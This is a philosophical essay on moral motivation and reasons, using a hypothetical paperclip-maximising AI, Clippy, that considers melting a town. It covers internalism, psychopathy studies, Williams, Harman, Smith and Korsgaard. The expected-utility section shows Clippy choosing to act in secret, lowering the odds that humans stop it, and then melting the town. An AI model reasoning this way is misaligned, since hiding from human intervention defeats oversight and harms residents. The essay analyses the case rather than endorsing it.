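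The connection between moral belief and motivation could also depend on other people. On Jon Tresan's communal version, a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with the same content come with motivation in the believer's community. He compares this to the rule that a planet must orbit a star. The rule means only that we wouldn't call something a planet if it didn't orbit a star, not that anything inside the planet forces it to.

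A Clippy that learned "wrong" from the residents, and accepts their corrections when it misuses the word, arguably belongs to their community for this purpose. If so, it can know that melting the town is wrong. In a world containing only Clippies, exactly the same belief wouldn't be a moral one, because nobody there has ever been moved by a belief of that kind. The simple form of internalism and Smith's form don't distinguish these cases, because their conditions concern only the agent.

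The communal version is easier to believe than the others, but it gives the residents less reassurance. It makes whether Clippy's belief counts as moral depend on what happens in other minds, so Clippy could have a moral belief and still not hesitate. Some externalists reject even this version. Joshua Gert and Alfred Mele replied to Lenman that we can imagine amoralists without a background of people who are motivated by their moral beliefs. Matthew Bedke suspects that people who think they can imagine this are tacitly assuming that background.

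### Does Anna believe that it is wrong?

Philosophers have argued over examples like these for decades without agreeing. In one survey of 102 metaethicists, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 externalism. Kauppinen observes in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation* (2013) that both sides can tell persuasive stories. People with no theory to defend might be better judges. Shaun Nichols asked 26 students about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care, and 85 per cent said that John really understood that it was wrong.

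Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, put the same story and question to 93 people online, and only 48 per cent said so. The researchers also thought the story was a poor test, because John might have had some slight motivation not to hurt people, and participants might have credited him with understanding so that they could blame him.

Participants in the study read about Anna, who is buying a phone. The shop has two identical ones at the same price, and if she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that not choosing the left phone is a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong". She has no impulse at all to choose it, and tells the cashier that she doesn't care which she gets. Different groups read different explanations of her indifference, and in one version she isn't indifferent.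 Each participant then answered one question, about whether Anna *understands*, *believes* or *herself thinks* that it is wrong not to choose the left phone. The groups had between 33 and 88 members.

| Anna's situation | Understands | Believes | Herself thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| She feels torn, but prefers the colour of the other phone | 85% | 80% | not asked |
| She is listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% | not asked |
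| She is a psychopath without empathy | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| The story gives no reason for her indifference | 55% | 36% | not asked |
| She calls acts "wrong" only because most people do | 51% | 45% | 20% |

People were much more likely to say that the psychopathic Anna understands that an act is wrong than that she believes it is. This wasn't because they wanted to blame her. When Anna tested a rifle by shooting a hiker, 58 per cent said she understood that it was wrong, compared with 62 per cent when she shot a motorcycle. In another group, people who blamed her more for her choice of phone were no more likely to say that she understood.

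The last row suggests that we should be careful with the 46 per cent who thought the psychopath believed it, because almost as many said "believes" when Anna was explicitly going by other people's use of the word, which is what Hare had in mind. Björnsson and colleagues tentatively conclude that most people have an internalist idea of moral belief. They suggest that people expect a moral judgement to come with motivation unless they can see what has got in the way, such as a personal crisis. Some of the groups were small, however, and the gap between the psychopath and the unexplained Anna on "believes" could easily be chance.

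If the suggestion is right, people should be reluctant to say that Clippy believes the melting is wrong, because Clippy never had any moral motivation for something to interfere with. But nobody has asked people about an agent like Clippy, and the evidence about humans is mixed. Strandberg and Björklund (2013), in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, found that ordinary people's answers gave little support to the best-known forms of internalism. Björnsson and colleagues, including Strandberg and Björklund, say that the stories in that study left open whether the characters had some moral motivation.

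### Psychopaths

According to Bromwich (2013), externalists usually cite psychopaths and people with depression as real-life examples of amoralists. Psychopaths often do terrible things without remorse, and psychologists have tried to find out whether they know these things are wrong.

The psychologist James Blair (1995) tested whether psychopathic offenders distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Wearing pyjamas to a restaurant and hitting the waiter are both against the rules. Most people think the pyjamas would be fine if the restaurant allowed them, but that hitting the waiter would be wrong whatever the restaurant's policy. Blair found that the offenders failed to distinguish the two kinds of rule in the usual way, which suggested that they don't really grasp what moral wrongness is. But an inmate who wants to seem reformed has a good reason to condemn everything on the list,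 including breaches of convention.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They told 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy that exactly half of the acts belonged in each category, so condemning everything was no longer an option. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest. *Psychopaths and blame* raises two doubts about this result. Knowing how many acts were of each kind helped the participants, and intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers. A clever offender can sort the acts by noticing how other people talk about them, as a predictor would. Offenders who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy scale, which covers traits such as shallow feelings and lack of remorse, did do worse.

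Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) base the conclusion in their title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, on a study of Dutch men. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record. Some dilemmas involved harming a person at a distance, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. Others involved harming someone by hand, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance, and the researchers found no significant difference between them.

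This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas about harming someone for the benefit of others, the psychopaths said yes noticeably more often. The men also had to answer the question "Would you do it?", which is a strange way to measure their moral judgements if psychopaths' choices don't follow those judgements. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, other researchers have found that psychopathy goes with a greater willingness to choose harm for the greater good, but not with judging it morally right.

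*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that separated people's own standards from their grasp of society's, which earlier tests had not done. Online participants with different levels of psychopathy said either whether they personally found an act acceptable or whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others in both respects. Someone whose own standards permit an act isn't an amoralist about it, because he doesn't judge it wrong.

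### Patients with frontal brain damage

Roskies thinks there are better examples of amoralists among people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to connect emotion with decisions. These patients score normally on tests of intelligence and reasoning and give much the same answers as other people to moral problems, but they have great trouble acting on those answers in their own lives. Most people sweat when they see something upsetting, which makes their skin conduct electricity slightly better, but these patients don't show this response. Roskies takes this as a sign that their moral judgements come without motivation, and calls them a "walking counterexample" to internalism.

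Her critics Michael Cholbi, Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that the patients may not have genuine moral beliefs, and that they may have some moral motivation after all. The patients' judgements aren't entirely normal, either. Cima and colleagues cite studies in which such patients were more willing than other people to endorse harming someone by hand to save several others. The missing skin response is also only indirect evidence about motivation, since many people act honestly without sweating.

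Even if Roskies is right about the patients, they are a problem mainly for simple internalism. Those injured as adults learned what "wrong" means before their injuries, and judging an act wrong presumably used to motivate them. An internalist who lets earlier judgements provide the link to motivation can agree that these patients still have moral beliefs.

### What humans can tell us about Clippy

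One clear case of a human who sincerely judged an act wrong and didn't care at all would refute simple internalism, and internalists could no longer use that view to rule out the knower. But such a case is hard to recognise. Björklund and colleagues report that some philosophers worry that people interpret the data according to the theory they already hold. Internalists can always say that the psychopath hasn't mastered the concept of wrongness, or that the patient cares a little, and externalists will find this unconvincing.

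Psychopaths are also much less like Clippy than they may seem. They grew up among people who praised and punished them, and they learned the word "wrong" from speakers who cared whether acts were wrong. Most want some of what other people want, such as money, comfort and admiration, and a psychopath can be furious when somebody cheats *him*. Psychopathy comes in degrees and researchers have to choose a cut-off score, so some psychopaths may have weak concern for others. Some might conceivably take Yudkowsky's pill. If a psychopath understands what it is to wrong someone, his understanding may depend on this upbringing and these desires and feelings, which Clippy lacks.

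Clippy may not share the psychopath's failures either. Kennett and Fine argue that psychopaths' moral statements are too inconsistent to show a real grasp of moral concepts. But psychopathic offenders are often impulsive, and the seven in the Dutch study whose IQ scores were available averaged 82. Clippy would use the residents' moral words with perfect consistency as long as this helped it get their steel.

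## What follows when a moral fact is explained to an agent and it acts as before?

Suppose a resident correctly explains to Clippy why it would be wrong to melt the town. Clippy asks good questions, becomes certain that she is right, and then lights the furnaces anyway. This could be because Clippy didn't really follow the explanation or isn't thinking straight, but a case small enough to calculate shows that there are other possibilities.

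### Two agents hear the same explanation

Take a much smaller town than before, with only enough steel for 5 million paperclips. If Clippy leaves it alone and buys steel elsewhere, it gets 3 million. Let $p$ be Clippy's credence that melting the town is wrong, meaning its degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $q$ be the probability that humans will stop the melting, which would leave Clippy with nothing. In millions of paperclips, melting is worth

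$$EU_{\text{Clippy}}(\text{melt}) = 5(1-q)$$

Clippy starts out undecided about the morality of melting, with $p$ at 0.5, and expects no interference, so melting is worth 5 million. The explanation raises $p$ to 1, but melting is still worth 5 million because the formula doesn't contain $p$.

Clippy then learns that humans will stop such an act with probability 0.6. Melting the town is now worth only 2 million, so it buys steel. But if it finds a way to work in secret that cuts the probability to 0.1, melting is worth 4.5 million, and it melts the town instead.

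Compare a scrupulous agent, which also wants paperclips but counts doing wrong as a loss of 3 million of them. If it expects no interference, melting is worth

$$EU_{\text{scrupulous}}(\text{melt}) = 5-3p$$

Here the explanation alone is enough to change the agent's choice.

| Agent and what it believes | Melting (millions) | Buying (millions) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clippy, unsure whether melting is wrong | 5 | 3 | Melts |
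| Clippy, certain that melting is wrong | 5 | 3 | Melts |
| Clippy, expecting humans to stop it with probability 0.6 | 2 | 3 | Buys |
| Clippy, working in secret, with that probability at 0.1 | 4.5 | 3 | Melts |
| Scrupulous agent, unsure whether melting is wrong | 3.5 | 3 | Melts |
| Scrupulous agent, certain that melting is wrong | 2 | 3 | Buys |

The two agents would also sacrifice different numbers of paperclips to hear the explanation. If the scrupulous agent could find out for certain whether melting is wrong before choosing, it would buy steel if it was and melt the town if it wasn't. It thinks these answers equally likely, so it would expect an outcome worth 4 million paperclips to it, compared with 3.5 million if it had to choose without knowing. It would therefore sacrifice up to half a million paperclips for a reliable answer. Clippy would sacrifice none, because it would melt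 the town either way. It might sacrifice many to learn what the residents *think* is wrong, since that would help it estimate $q$.

We can't learn all this from a single unchanged choice. An agent that counted wrongdoing as a loss of only 1 million paperclips would value melting the town at 4.5 million before the explanation and 4 million after it. It would melt the town both times, as Clippy would, even though the explanation had some effect on it. To tell the two agents apart, the residents could offer enough steel for 4.2 million paperclips. The first agent would take the offer once it was certain that melting was wrong, and Clippy would refuse.

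### Four diagnoses

The agent may not have understood. Perhaps the scrupulous agent thought the resident was talking about the town's by-laws, so its credence that melting is wrong stayed at 0.5 and it melted the town. A better explanation would have stopped it. We have supposed that Clippy's credence rose to 1, though anyone who thinks Clippy uses moral words only in inverted commas will say it is certain of something else. One LessWrong commenter claimed that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. Another jokingly replied that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood their ineffable appeal. This is a fair point, because if understanding a value requires being moved by it, we don't understand Clippy either, although we can predict what it will do and explain why.

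The agent may have understood the explanation and acted irrationally. A scrupulous agent that was certain melting was wrong, and valued melting at 2 million and buying at 3 million, would clearly be irrational if it melted the town anyway, because it would be failing by its own standard. But Clippy prefers 5 million to 3 million, so anyone who calls it irrational needs a standard of rationality that doesn't come from its goal.

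Another possibility is that the agent understood and had no reason to comply. It is also possible that this kind of explanation could never have changed what it did. The first is a claim about reasons and the second is a claim about causes. Suppose Clippy's makers built it to ignore everything it hears over the church loudspeaker, and the residents use the loudspeaker to announce that they will stop any melting with probability 0.6. By Clippy's own standard, it now has a good reason to buy steel, but the announcement could never have affected it. Conversely, if the sound of a sermon tripped a faulty switch and shut down the furnaces, the sermon would have stopped Clippy without giving it a reason to stop.

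A paperclip maximiser, by definition, chooses actions only by how many paperclips it expects them to produce. Explaining a moral fact to Clippy therefore won't change what it does if the explanation contains no information about how many paperclips its actions will produce. The definition doesn't settle whether Clippy has a reason to comply.

### The Tortoise's notebook

An argument can fail to persuade someone even in geometry. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles tries to get the Tortoise to accept a conclusion from Euclid. Yudkowsky's essay *Created Already In Motion* sets out the steps. Premise A is that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. Premise B is that two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to some third thing. The conclusion, Z, is that those two sides are equal.

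The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks him to write this down as a further premise, C, and accepts it, but he still doesn't accept Z, because nobody has yet told him that if A, B *and* C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as D, and then needs E. Some months later, the Tortoise reckons that they have reached step one thousand and one, with several million still to come.

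Achilles mistakenly treats the step from premises to conclusion as another premise. Yudkowsky says that to follow an argument to its conclusion, a mind needs a process that adds the conclusion to its beliefs when it already believes the premises. A rock has no such process, and reciting more premises to it won't create one.

The resident could easily fill a notebook with premises, as Achilles does. She writes that it is wrong to destroy people's homes for scrap, and that melting the town would do this. Clippy, unlike the Tortoise, immediately concludes that melting the town is wrong. She adds that nobody ought to do what is wrong, and Clippy concludes that it ought not to melt the town. She adds that anyone who ought not to do something should leave it undone. Clippy agrees with this too, but keeps the furnaces running.

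Whether Clippy is making the same mistake as Carroll's Tortoise depends on what a moral judgement is. The Tortoise accepts A, B and the statement that Z must be true if they are, but he won't conclude Z, so his reasoning is plainly defective. Clippy has drawn every conclusion that follows but doesn't act on them. If judging that one ought to do something commits one to planning to do it, as Wedgwood thinks, then Clippy has left out a step too. If the judgement is only a belief about the world, Clippy has finished reasoning and has no use for the result. We can't tell from Carroll's story which view of moral judgement is right.

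Moral conclusions can't make anybody act by themselves, but this is less reason to be suspicious of them given that the same is true of "Melting the town leads to the most paperclips". Clippy acts on that conclusion because its makers, or some accident of its training, gave it a mechanism that turns such conclusions into actions. A resident who sees that the school is on fire and picks up a hose doesn't need a further premise telling her to act on what she has seen. If she did, adding one wouldn't help, because she would then need another premise telling her to act on that one.

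### Is there an argument that every mind would accept?

Yudkowsky generalised the point in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), which claims that for any argument, however convincing to us, some possible mind would not accept it. He first argues that if we consider only minds that take a trillion bits or fewer to specify, a claim about all of them has roughly two to the power of a trillion chances to be false. That number alone doesn't prove that such a claim is false, because some claims are true of all these minds, such as that none of them takes more than a trillion bits to specify.

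His second argument, which is better, starts from the fact that any mind that accepts an argument does so through some physical event. In his example, a transistor puts out +3 volts at the moment of assent. Someone could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor beneath the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. For an argument to convince every mind, something would have to stop the grey man, and nobody built anything into the machine that would. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds".

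The residents would therefore be as mistaken as most of the Pebblesorters if they relied on an argument that no intelligent machine could resist.

Some readers went further and took the essay as a refutation of moral realism. Another LessWrong writer answered that the same claim holds of mathematics and science. A possible mind could accept "If A then B" and "A" but refuse to conclude "B". Another, as in Chappell's example, could expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. If asked why it keeps using a method that never works, it could answer that the method has never worked before. A third could be certain that a monkey filled an urn with ten balls, choosing each one independently with a 1/4 chance of picking red. After drawing three red balls, it would still give the next ball a 1/4 chance of being red, because it assumes that each ball's colour is independent of the others.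 If it treated everything this way, it would never learn anything. We don't infer from the possibility of such minds that there are no facts about urns or logic, so we shouldn't infer from the possibility of Clippy that there are no moral facts.

A commenter replied that people use "universally compelling argument" in two senses. In the first, the argument would convince even a rock, and no subject has arguments like that. In the second, it would convince every sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. There are arguments of this second kind for relativity and quantum mechanics, but apparently none that would get a sane and intelligent paperclip maximiser to value life or justice. Someone else suspected that the second sense is circular, because if "sane" just means "convinced by arguments like ours", all sane minds accept them by definition.

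It seems possible to avoid the trick by asking how well a mind does by its own standard. A mind that wants to live and knows a drink is poisonous, but concludes that it should drink it, will soon die. If Clippy faced a 60 per cent chance of being stopped but miscalculated the value of melting the town as 4 million paperclips, it would melt the town and lose a million paperclips on average. So an agent has some reason to get its arithmetic right whatever it wants. But Clippy loses nothing by ignoring the fact that melting the town is wrong, unless humans punish it for doing so.

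The comparison with mathematics therefore rebuts one bad argument against moral facts, but it doesn't show that moral facts exist or that they give Clippy a reason to do anything. A realist can say that moral truths need not help agents get what they want. "You ought to stop" could then be true and still be of almost no use to Clippy.

### Williams on reasons

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody has a reason to do something unless it is suitably connected to motives they already have. His essay *Internal and external reasons* distinguishes two ways of understanding "A has a reason to do X". The internal interpretation makes this sentence false if A has no motive that doing X would serve, while the external interpretation allows it to be true whatever A's motives are.

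The internal interpretation ties an agent's reasons to its desires, but it allows that the agent can be wrong about what reasons it has. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle that he thinks contains gin, but it contains petrol. It would be odd to say that he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. He only thinks he has one, because a desire gives no reason for an act when a false belief connects the two. People can also have reasons they don't know about. Clippy arguably has a reason to buy steel even before it hears that humans will stop the melting with probability 0.6.

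Williams counts loyalties, emotional reactions and ways of evaluating things among an agent's motives, as well as desires. These motives can change as the agent deliberates. Someone who imagines more vividly what an act would involve may lose the desire to do it, or gain a new desire. A foundry owner who says he cares nothing about the children he employs may therefore have a reason to stop employing them, if an hour of paying attention on the foundry floor would change his mind. Williams accepts that there is no sharp boundary between this sort of deliberation and a conversion.

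His example of an external reason comes from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. The family doesn't withdraw its claim on learning this. Williams argues against such claims roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for an act, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what they did.
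2. An external reason can't explain Owen's enlisting by itself, since it is supposed to have been there all along, while he had no motive to enlist.
3. Owen's coming to *believe* that he has the reason could explain it. But once he believes it, he has a relevant motive, so he also has an internal reason.
4. The defender of external reasons must therefore explain how he could come to believe it. A rousing speech wouldn't be enough, because he has to acquire the belief and the motive by considering the matter correctly.
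5. That seems to mean that Owen would come to be motivated if he deliberated rationally, whatever motives he started with.
6. But deliberation has to start from some motive, and he has none that leads to enlisting. So the external claim is false.

Williams thinks we seldom know enough about another person to be sure they have no internal reason. If a man says he doesn't care about his health and we tell him he has reason to take his medicine, we may be thinking that at some level he must want to be well. We can be sure about Clippy because we have stipulated its only motive. Even if it imagines the burning school in perfect detail, only the iron bears on what it wants.

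If Williams is right, the explanation gave Clippy no reason to stop. The residents can still call it cruel and say that things would be much better if it stopped. Williams allows such criticisms even of people whom no deliberation would change. But if the residents imply that Clippy is being irrational, that is what he calls "bluff". He leaves open whether "A ought to do X" means the same as "A has a reason to do X". Someone could therefore accept his argument and still think that Clippy *ought* to stop, as long as she doesn't think this gives Clippy a reason to.

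According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Kant held that knowing that an act is right is enough to give a person a reason to do it.

### McDowell's reply

John McDowell praises Williams's flexible account of motives but doubts that it rules out external reasons. McDowell (2012) points out in *Might there be external reasons?* that Williams's view implies that ethical considerations are reasons only for people whose motives they can engage, and may leave others unmoved.

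McDowell's reply concerns the fourth and fifth steps of Williams's argument. He accepts that Owen may have to come to see the matter correctly, but questions why Owen must get there by deliberating from the motives he already has. People don't usually acquire their ethical outlook that way. Parents and teachers teach children to notice and care when somebody is hurt or humiliated, long before the children could follow an argument for doing so. Someone who missed this upbringing may be unable to reason his way to what he missed. He might need something more like a conversion, and McDowell sees no reason why a conversion couldn't leave him seeing things more accurately. If it does, the considerations he now responds to may have been reasons for him all along.

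On this view, we can say that someone has a reason he ignores without accusing him of irrationality, so Williams's charge of bluff does not apply. McDowell draws on Aristotle, for whom a good upbringing enables people to see demands that were there whether or not they knew it. In *Moral Realism without Values*, Birondo (2006) develops this idea into an account on which the reasons for acting are simply some of the morally relevant facts of the situation. One reason not to melt the town would then be that people live there. Clippy has known this fact from the start but lacks the ability to see that it counts against melting the town.

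If McDowell is right, a resident who tells Clippy that it has a reason to stop may be telling the truth, and Clippy may be too badly made to appreciate that reason. Many people want to say roughly this, but it is easier to accept about a human who had a bad childhood than about Clippy, which nobody could have brought up differently. An engineer would have to replace Clippy's goal to convert it. The same engineer might be able to alter a resident's brain so that she cared only about paperclips, and she might then feel that she finally saw what mattered.

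McDowell would say that the engineer has improved Clippy's vision and ruined the resident's. I see no way to defend that judgement without relying on an ethical outlook that Clippy doesn't share. McDowell would probably accept this, since he doesn't think ethical judgements need support from outside ethics. But it means his reply won't persuade anyone who was asking why Clippy's situation should count as blindness.

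### "Ought" and "evil"

In a 1975 paper, later translated as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that we shouldn't even say that such an agent ought to stop. One of his examples is close to Clippy. Intelligent beings from outer space land on Earth, and the fact that an action would hurt a human gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thought we would resist them and regard them as terrible enemies, but that it would be odd to say that they *ought* not to attack us, or that it would be wrong *of them* to do so.

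Harman says the same about a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting the "family" and despising everyone else, and whose next job is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. The employee would find our moral arguments funny. We can call him a criminal and send the police after him, but Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that the employee ought not to kill Ortcutt.

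Harman calls judgements about what somebody morally ought to do, or about what it would be right or wrong of them to do, inner judgements. He thinks that when we make one, we imply that the agent has reasons to act accordingly, and we endorse those reasons ourselves. The reasons have to come from goals, desires or intentions that we take the agent to share with us. So he analyses the moral "ought" as a relation with four places:

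$$\text{Ought}(A, D, C, M)$$

For Harman, the inner judgement that agent $A$ ought to do $D$ means roughly that, given $A$'s motivating attitudes $M$ and considerations $C$, the best reasons support $A$ doing $D$. People usually leave $M$ unspoken, much as they call a dog large without saying whether they are comparing it with chihuahuas or with dogs in general. Harman argues that these attitudes, which the speaker and agent share, are intentions to keep to an agreement, usually a tacit one. This makes him a relativist about inner judgements.

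Harman finds it strange to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the murder of the Jews, because the remark sounds too weak, but he doesn't find it strange to call Hitler evil. He denies that this is because the crime was too enormous for the word "wrong". Stalin was also responsible for murder on a vast scale, but someone who thinks well of him might believe that he ordered it with great reluctance, to prevent what he thought would be an even worse disaster. If we agreed, we could naturally say that Stalin ought not to have done it, because we would be imagining a man whom our moral considerations could motivate.

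"Ought" also has uses that don't presuppose shared motives. It can express an expectation ("Clippy ought to be here by noon"), identify what would best serve an agent's goal ("Clippy ought to start with the bridges"), or say that a situation would be bad ("Towns ought not to be melted down"). So the residents' original sentence, "The town ought not to be melted down", can be acceptable on Harman's view, because they can use it to evaluate what is happening without implying anything about Clippy's motives. They make a mistake only when they tell Clippy "You ought to stop" as a moral judgement about what it should do.

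This conclusion relies on Harman's assumption, much like Williams's, that an agent's reasons have to come from its goals, desires or intentions. Harman puts off arguing against Kantians, who think that reason itself can motivate. A Kantian who thinks that Clippy has a reason to spare the town can accept that inner judgements imply reasons and still tell Clippy that it ought to stop.

The same premise affects a test that Harman tried on his students and describes in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*. He asked them to suppose that invulnerable Martians land on Earth, care nothing about humans, and have no reason to refrain from harming them. He then asked whether the Martians ought to refrain. Some students said no. Others said yes, but gave way when he reminded them that the Martians had no reason to. A third kind of student replied that she had thought he meant no *self-interested* reason,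 and didn't see how the Martians could lack a moral one. Harman takes that reply as strong evidence that the student isn't a relativist. But she is also objecting to his description of the case, and she would be right to make the same objection about Clippy. We have stipulated that Clippy wants only paperclips, and we need an argument like Williams's to conclude from this that it has no reason to spare anyone.

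In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Loren Lomasky thinks Harman has mistaken a pointless remark for a defective one. He agrees that some things can't be the subject of inner judgements. If a friend's station wagon hits a pedestrian, we can tell the friend that he ought not to have done it, but it would be senseless to say this to the car. The same goes for a man with brain damage who frightens a child by stroking his hair and can neither understand the criticism nor respond to it. But if we told the gangster, "We all have our jobs to do, so you ought to go and kill Ortcutt," he would understand and probably agree. Lomasky argues that if this sentence makes sense, its denial does too.

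Harman could answer that the gangster's "ought" depends on the gang's attitudes and ours depends on attitudes he doesn't have, so the two claims don't really contradict each other. Lomasky objects that this uses Harman's theory to explain away evidence against it. Lomasky's own comparison is also hard to apply to Clippy. His car and his brain-damaged man can neither understand moral criticism nor respond to it, whereas Clippy understands it completely and still can't respond. Lomasky thinks the gangster has some conception of what is good, though a very different one from ours, but Clippy may have none.

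Lomasky's other argument, which helps the residents more, is that saying "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" can have a point even if the gangster will never listen, because somebody else might. Lomasky imagines saying it to a Kantian who hates murder but worries that the gangster, having signed a contract, should keep his promise. Similarly, a resident might say "Clippy ought to stop" to the manager of the gasworks, who has promised to supply the furnaces and is wondering whether to open the valve.

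## Would a fully rational agent come to care about morality?

When Harman argued that we can't tell Clippy it ought to stop, he assumed that an agent's reasons come from its own goals, desires or intentions. Moral rationalists deny this. They hold that a fully rational agent would be moved by moral requirements, whatever it wanted to begin with. If they are right, no paperclip maximiser is fully rational. If Clippy reasoned perfectly, it would come to care about the town for its own sake and would no longer be a paperclip maximiser.

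### Would all rational agents want the same things?

Michael Smith's internalism linked moral judgement to what we would want if we were fully rational. In *The Moral Problem* he added that people have reasons for action only if all fully rational agents would want the same things. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) sets out what Smith meant by "fully rational". Such an agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and it deliberates correctly. It imagines its options vividly, makes no mistakes about how to get what it wants, and tries to make its desires coherent and justified as a set. Smith could have guaranteed agreement by adding that a fully rational agent cares about people, but that would have made his claim trivial.

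Clippy seems to pass this test already. It could know everything about the town and imagine the burning school in perfect detail, and it has only one basic desire, so its basic desires can't conflict. Why, then, did Smith expect it to change?

Smith required agreement among all *possible* fully rational beings because he thought that moral facts couldn't depend on what people happen to want. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) gives the example of a world in which everybody happens to want only pleasure. Their agreement would still be an accident, because people in another possible world might all want something else. Smith's requirement includes any fully rational Clippy, and a single holdout is enough to prevent agreement. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that requiring unanimity leaves Smith without a good answer to Harman's example of a successful criminal.

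Smith doesn't require everyone to like the same drinks. He prefers beer to wine, but he agrees that if he preferred wine, a bar with good wine would give him a reason to go there. We can't treat Clippy's desire for paperclips the same way, by agreeing that anyone who wants paperclips should try to get them, because the desire is more like an ideal than a taste. Sobel borrows this distinction from Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, so his dislike is a matter of taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants himself not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Similarly, if somebody were about to alter Clippy so that it wanted pencils, it would still prefer its altered self to make paperclips. For Clippy and the residents to want the same things, one side would have to give up an ideal.

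Smith's evidence that fully rational agents would come to want the same things was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended some long disputes. Sobel replies that people have often agreed because of bad logic, religious authority, or the weakness of anyone who might have objected, and usually within a community that already shared much of its moral vocabulary. Smith needed examples of good arguments producing agreement among people who started out wanting radically different things. Even those examples would be only weak evidence about a paperclip maximiser, since they would all involve humans.

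Sobel also doubts that reasons depend on agreement. If they did, one fully rational Clippy would leave someone with no reason to choose an ice cream she likes over one that disgusts her, or even to avoid pain, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously.

Smith now says his attempt to vindicate morality in this way failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's arguments and revise their own views until they fit together. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon thinks that right and wrong depend on principles people could agree on. To tell which is the ideal reasoner, we need to know which started from credible premises. We can't pick the premises that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because we were supposed to learn that truth from what ideal reasoners agree on.

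Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for ranking their members. A good parasite, for example, is one that feeds successfully at its host's expense. For Smith, an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do, and would still do so if its circumstances were different. Other agents can get in its way, and so can its later self if that self wants something else. Smith concludes that all possible ideal agents would share two strong desires, though they could differ about much else. They would want all agents to be able to learn about the world and get what they want, and they would want not to interfere when others do this.

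Clippy has neither desire, so it is a poor agent by this standard. But it is already quite reliable in Smith's sense, because its future selves and copies will want exactly what it wants now, and it can overpower the residents. Smith would reply that Clippy would fail in slightly different circumstances where the residents were stronger.

But we could also describe ideal agents as all wanting paperclips and living only among others who do. They would rarely frustrate one another's plans either, but nobody would infer that we all have reason to make paperclips. Smith could answer that concern for agents' abilities is connected to being an agent, whereas paperclips aren't. That seems right, but Clippy can still ask why it should want to be a good agent in this sense, just as a tapeworm with a choice could ask why it should want to be a good parasite.

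### Korsgaard and Caligula

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard begins with what it is like to make a decision. In lectures published online by the Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), she imagines a lawyer whose dead client left his fortune to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will among his papers that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She is tempted to suppress it. The thought fills her with disapproval, but she decides that she disapproves only because such acts usually do harm, whereas this one would do good. Korsgaard asks why the lawyer should stop there, since she can also ask whether the good it would do is really a reason to suppress the will.

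Korsgaard thinks that other animals act on their desires, while a person can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Someone who decides that she should is adopting a principle, or a law for herself. Kant's categorical imperative, as Korsgaard reads it, requires only that a person's principle be one she can will as a law. Korsgaard admits that this isn't yet morality. An egoist has a law too, and so does somebody who treats every passing desire as a reason. "Do whatever leads to the most paperclips" would also be a law. What she calls the moral law further requires that we act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to follow together.

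Korsgaard asks why we adopt the principles we do. She thinks they express our practical identities, the descriptions under which we value ourselves, such as "parent", "friend" or "nurse". A person can give up any one of these identities, but without any she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. She needs them because she is a reflective creature who can't act without reasons. So Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value being such a creature, and must value it in other people too.

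Gibbard replied to Korsgaard that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise the suffering in the world (reported in Petersen 2016, *Superintelligence as superethical*). This Caligula can step back from his desire, consider it calmly, and endorse it. He may have to value his own power to choose, if only because it helps him make people suffer. But he doesn't have to value the same power in his victims, any more than a general who values his own army has to value the enemy's. Korsgaard would say that he can't treat his reasons as reasons only for him, but it is hard to see how he contradicts himself if he does.

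A paperclip maximiser may never begin this line of reasoning. Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that every question it needs to answer is factual, such as how many paperclips an action would produce. Even when it examines its own code closely, it asks only whether a change would lead to more paperclips, never whether its goal is *justified*. Korsgaard could reply that it isn't a rational agent and is more like a very capable animal. That would protect her claim about rational agents, but the residents would still have to deal with the maximiser.

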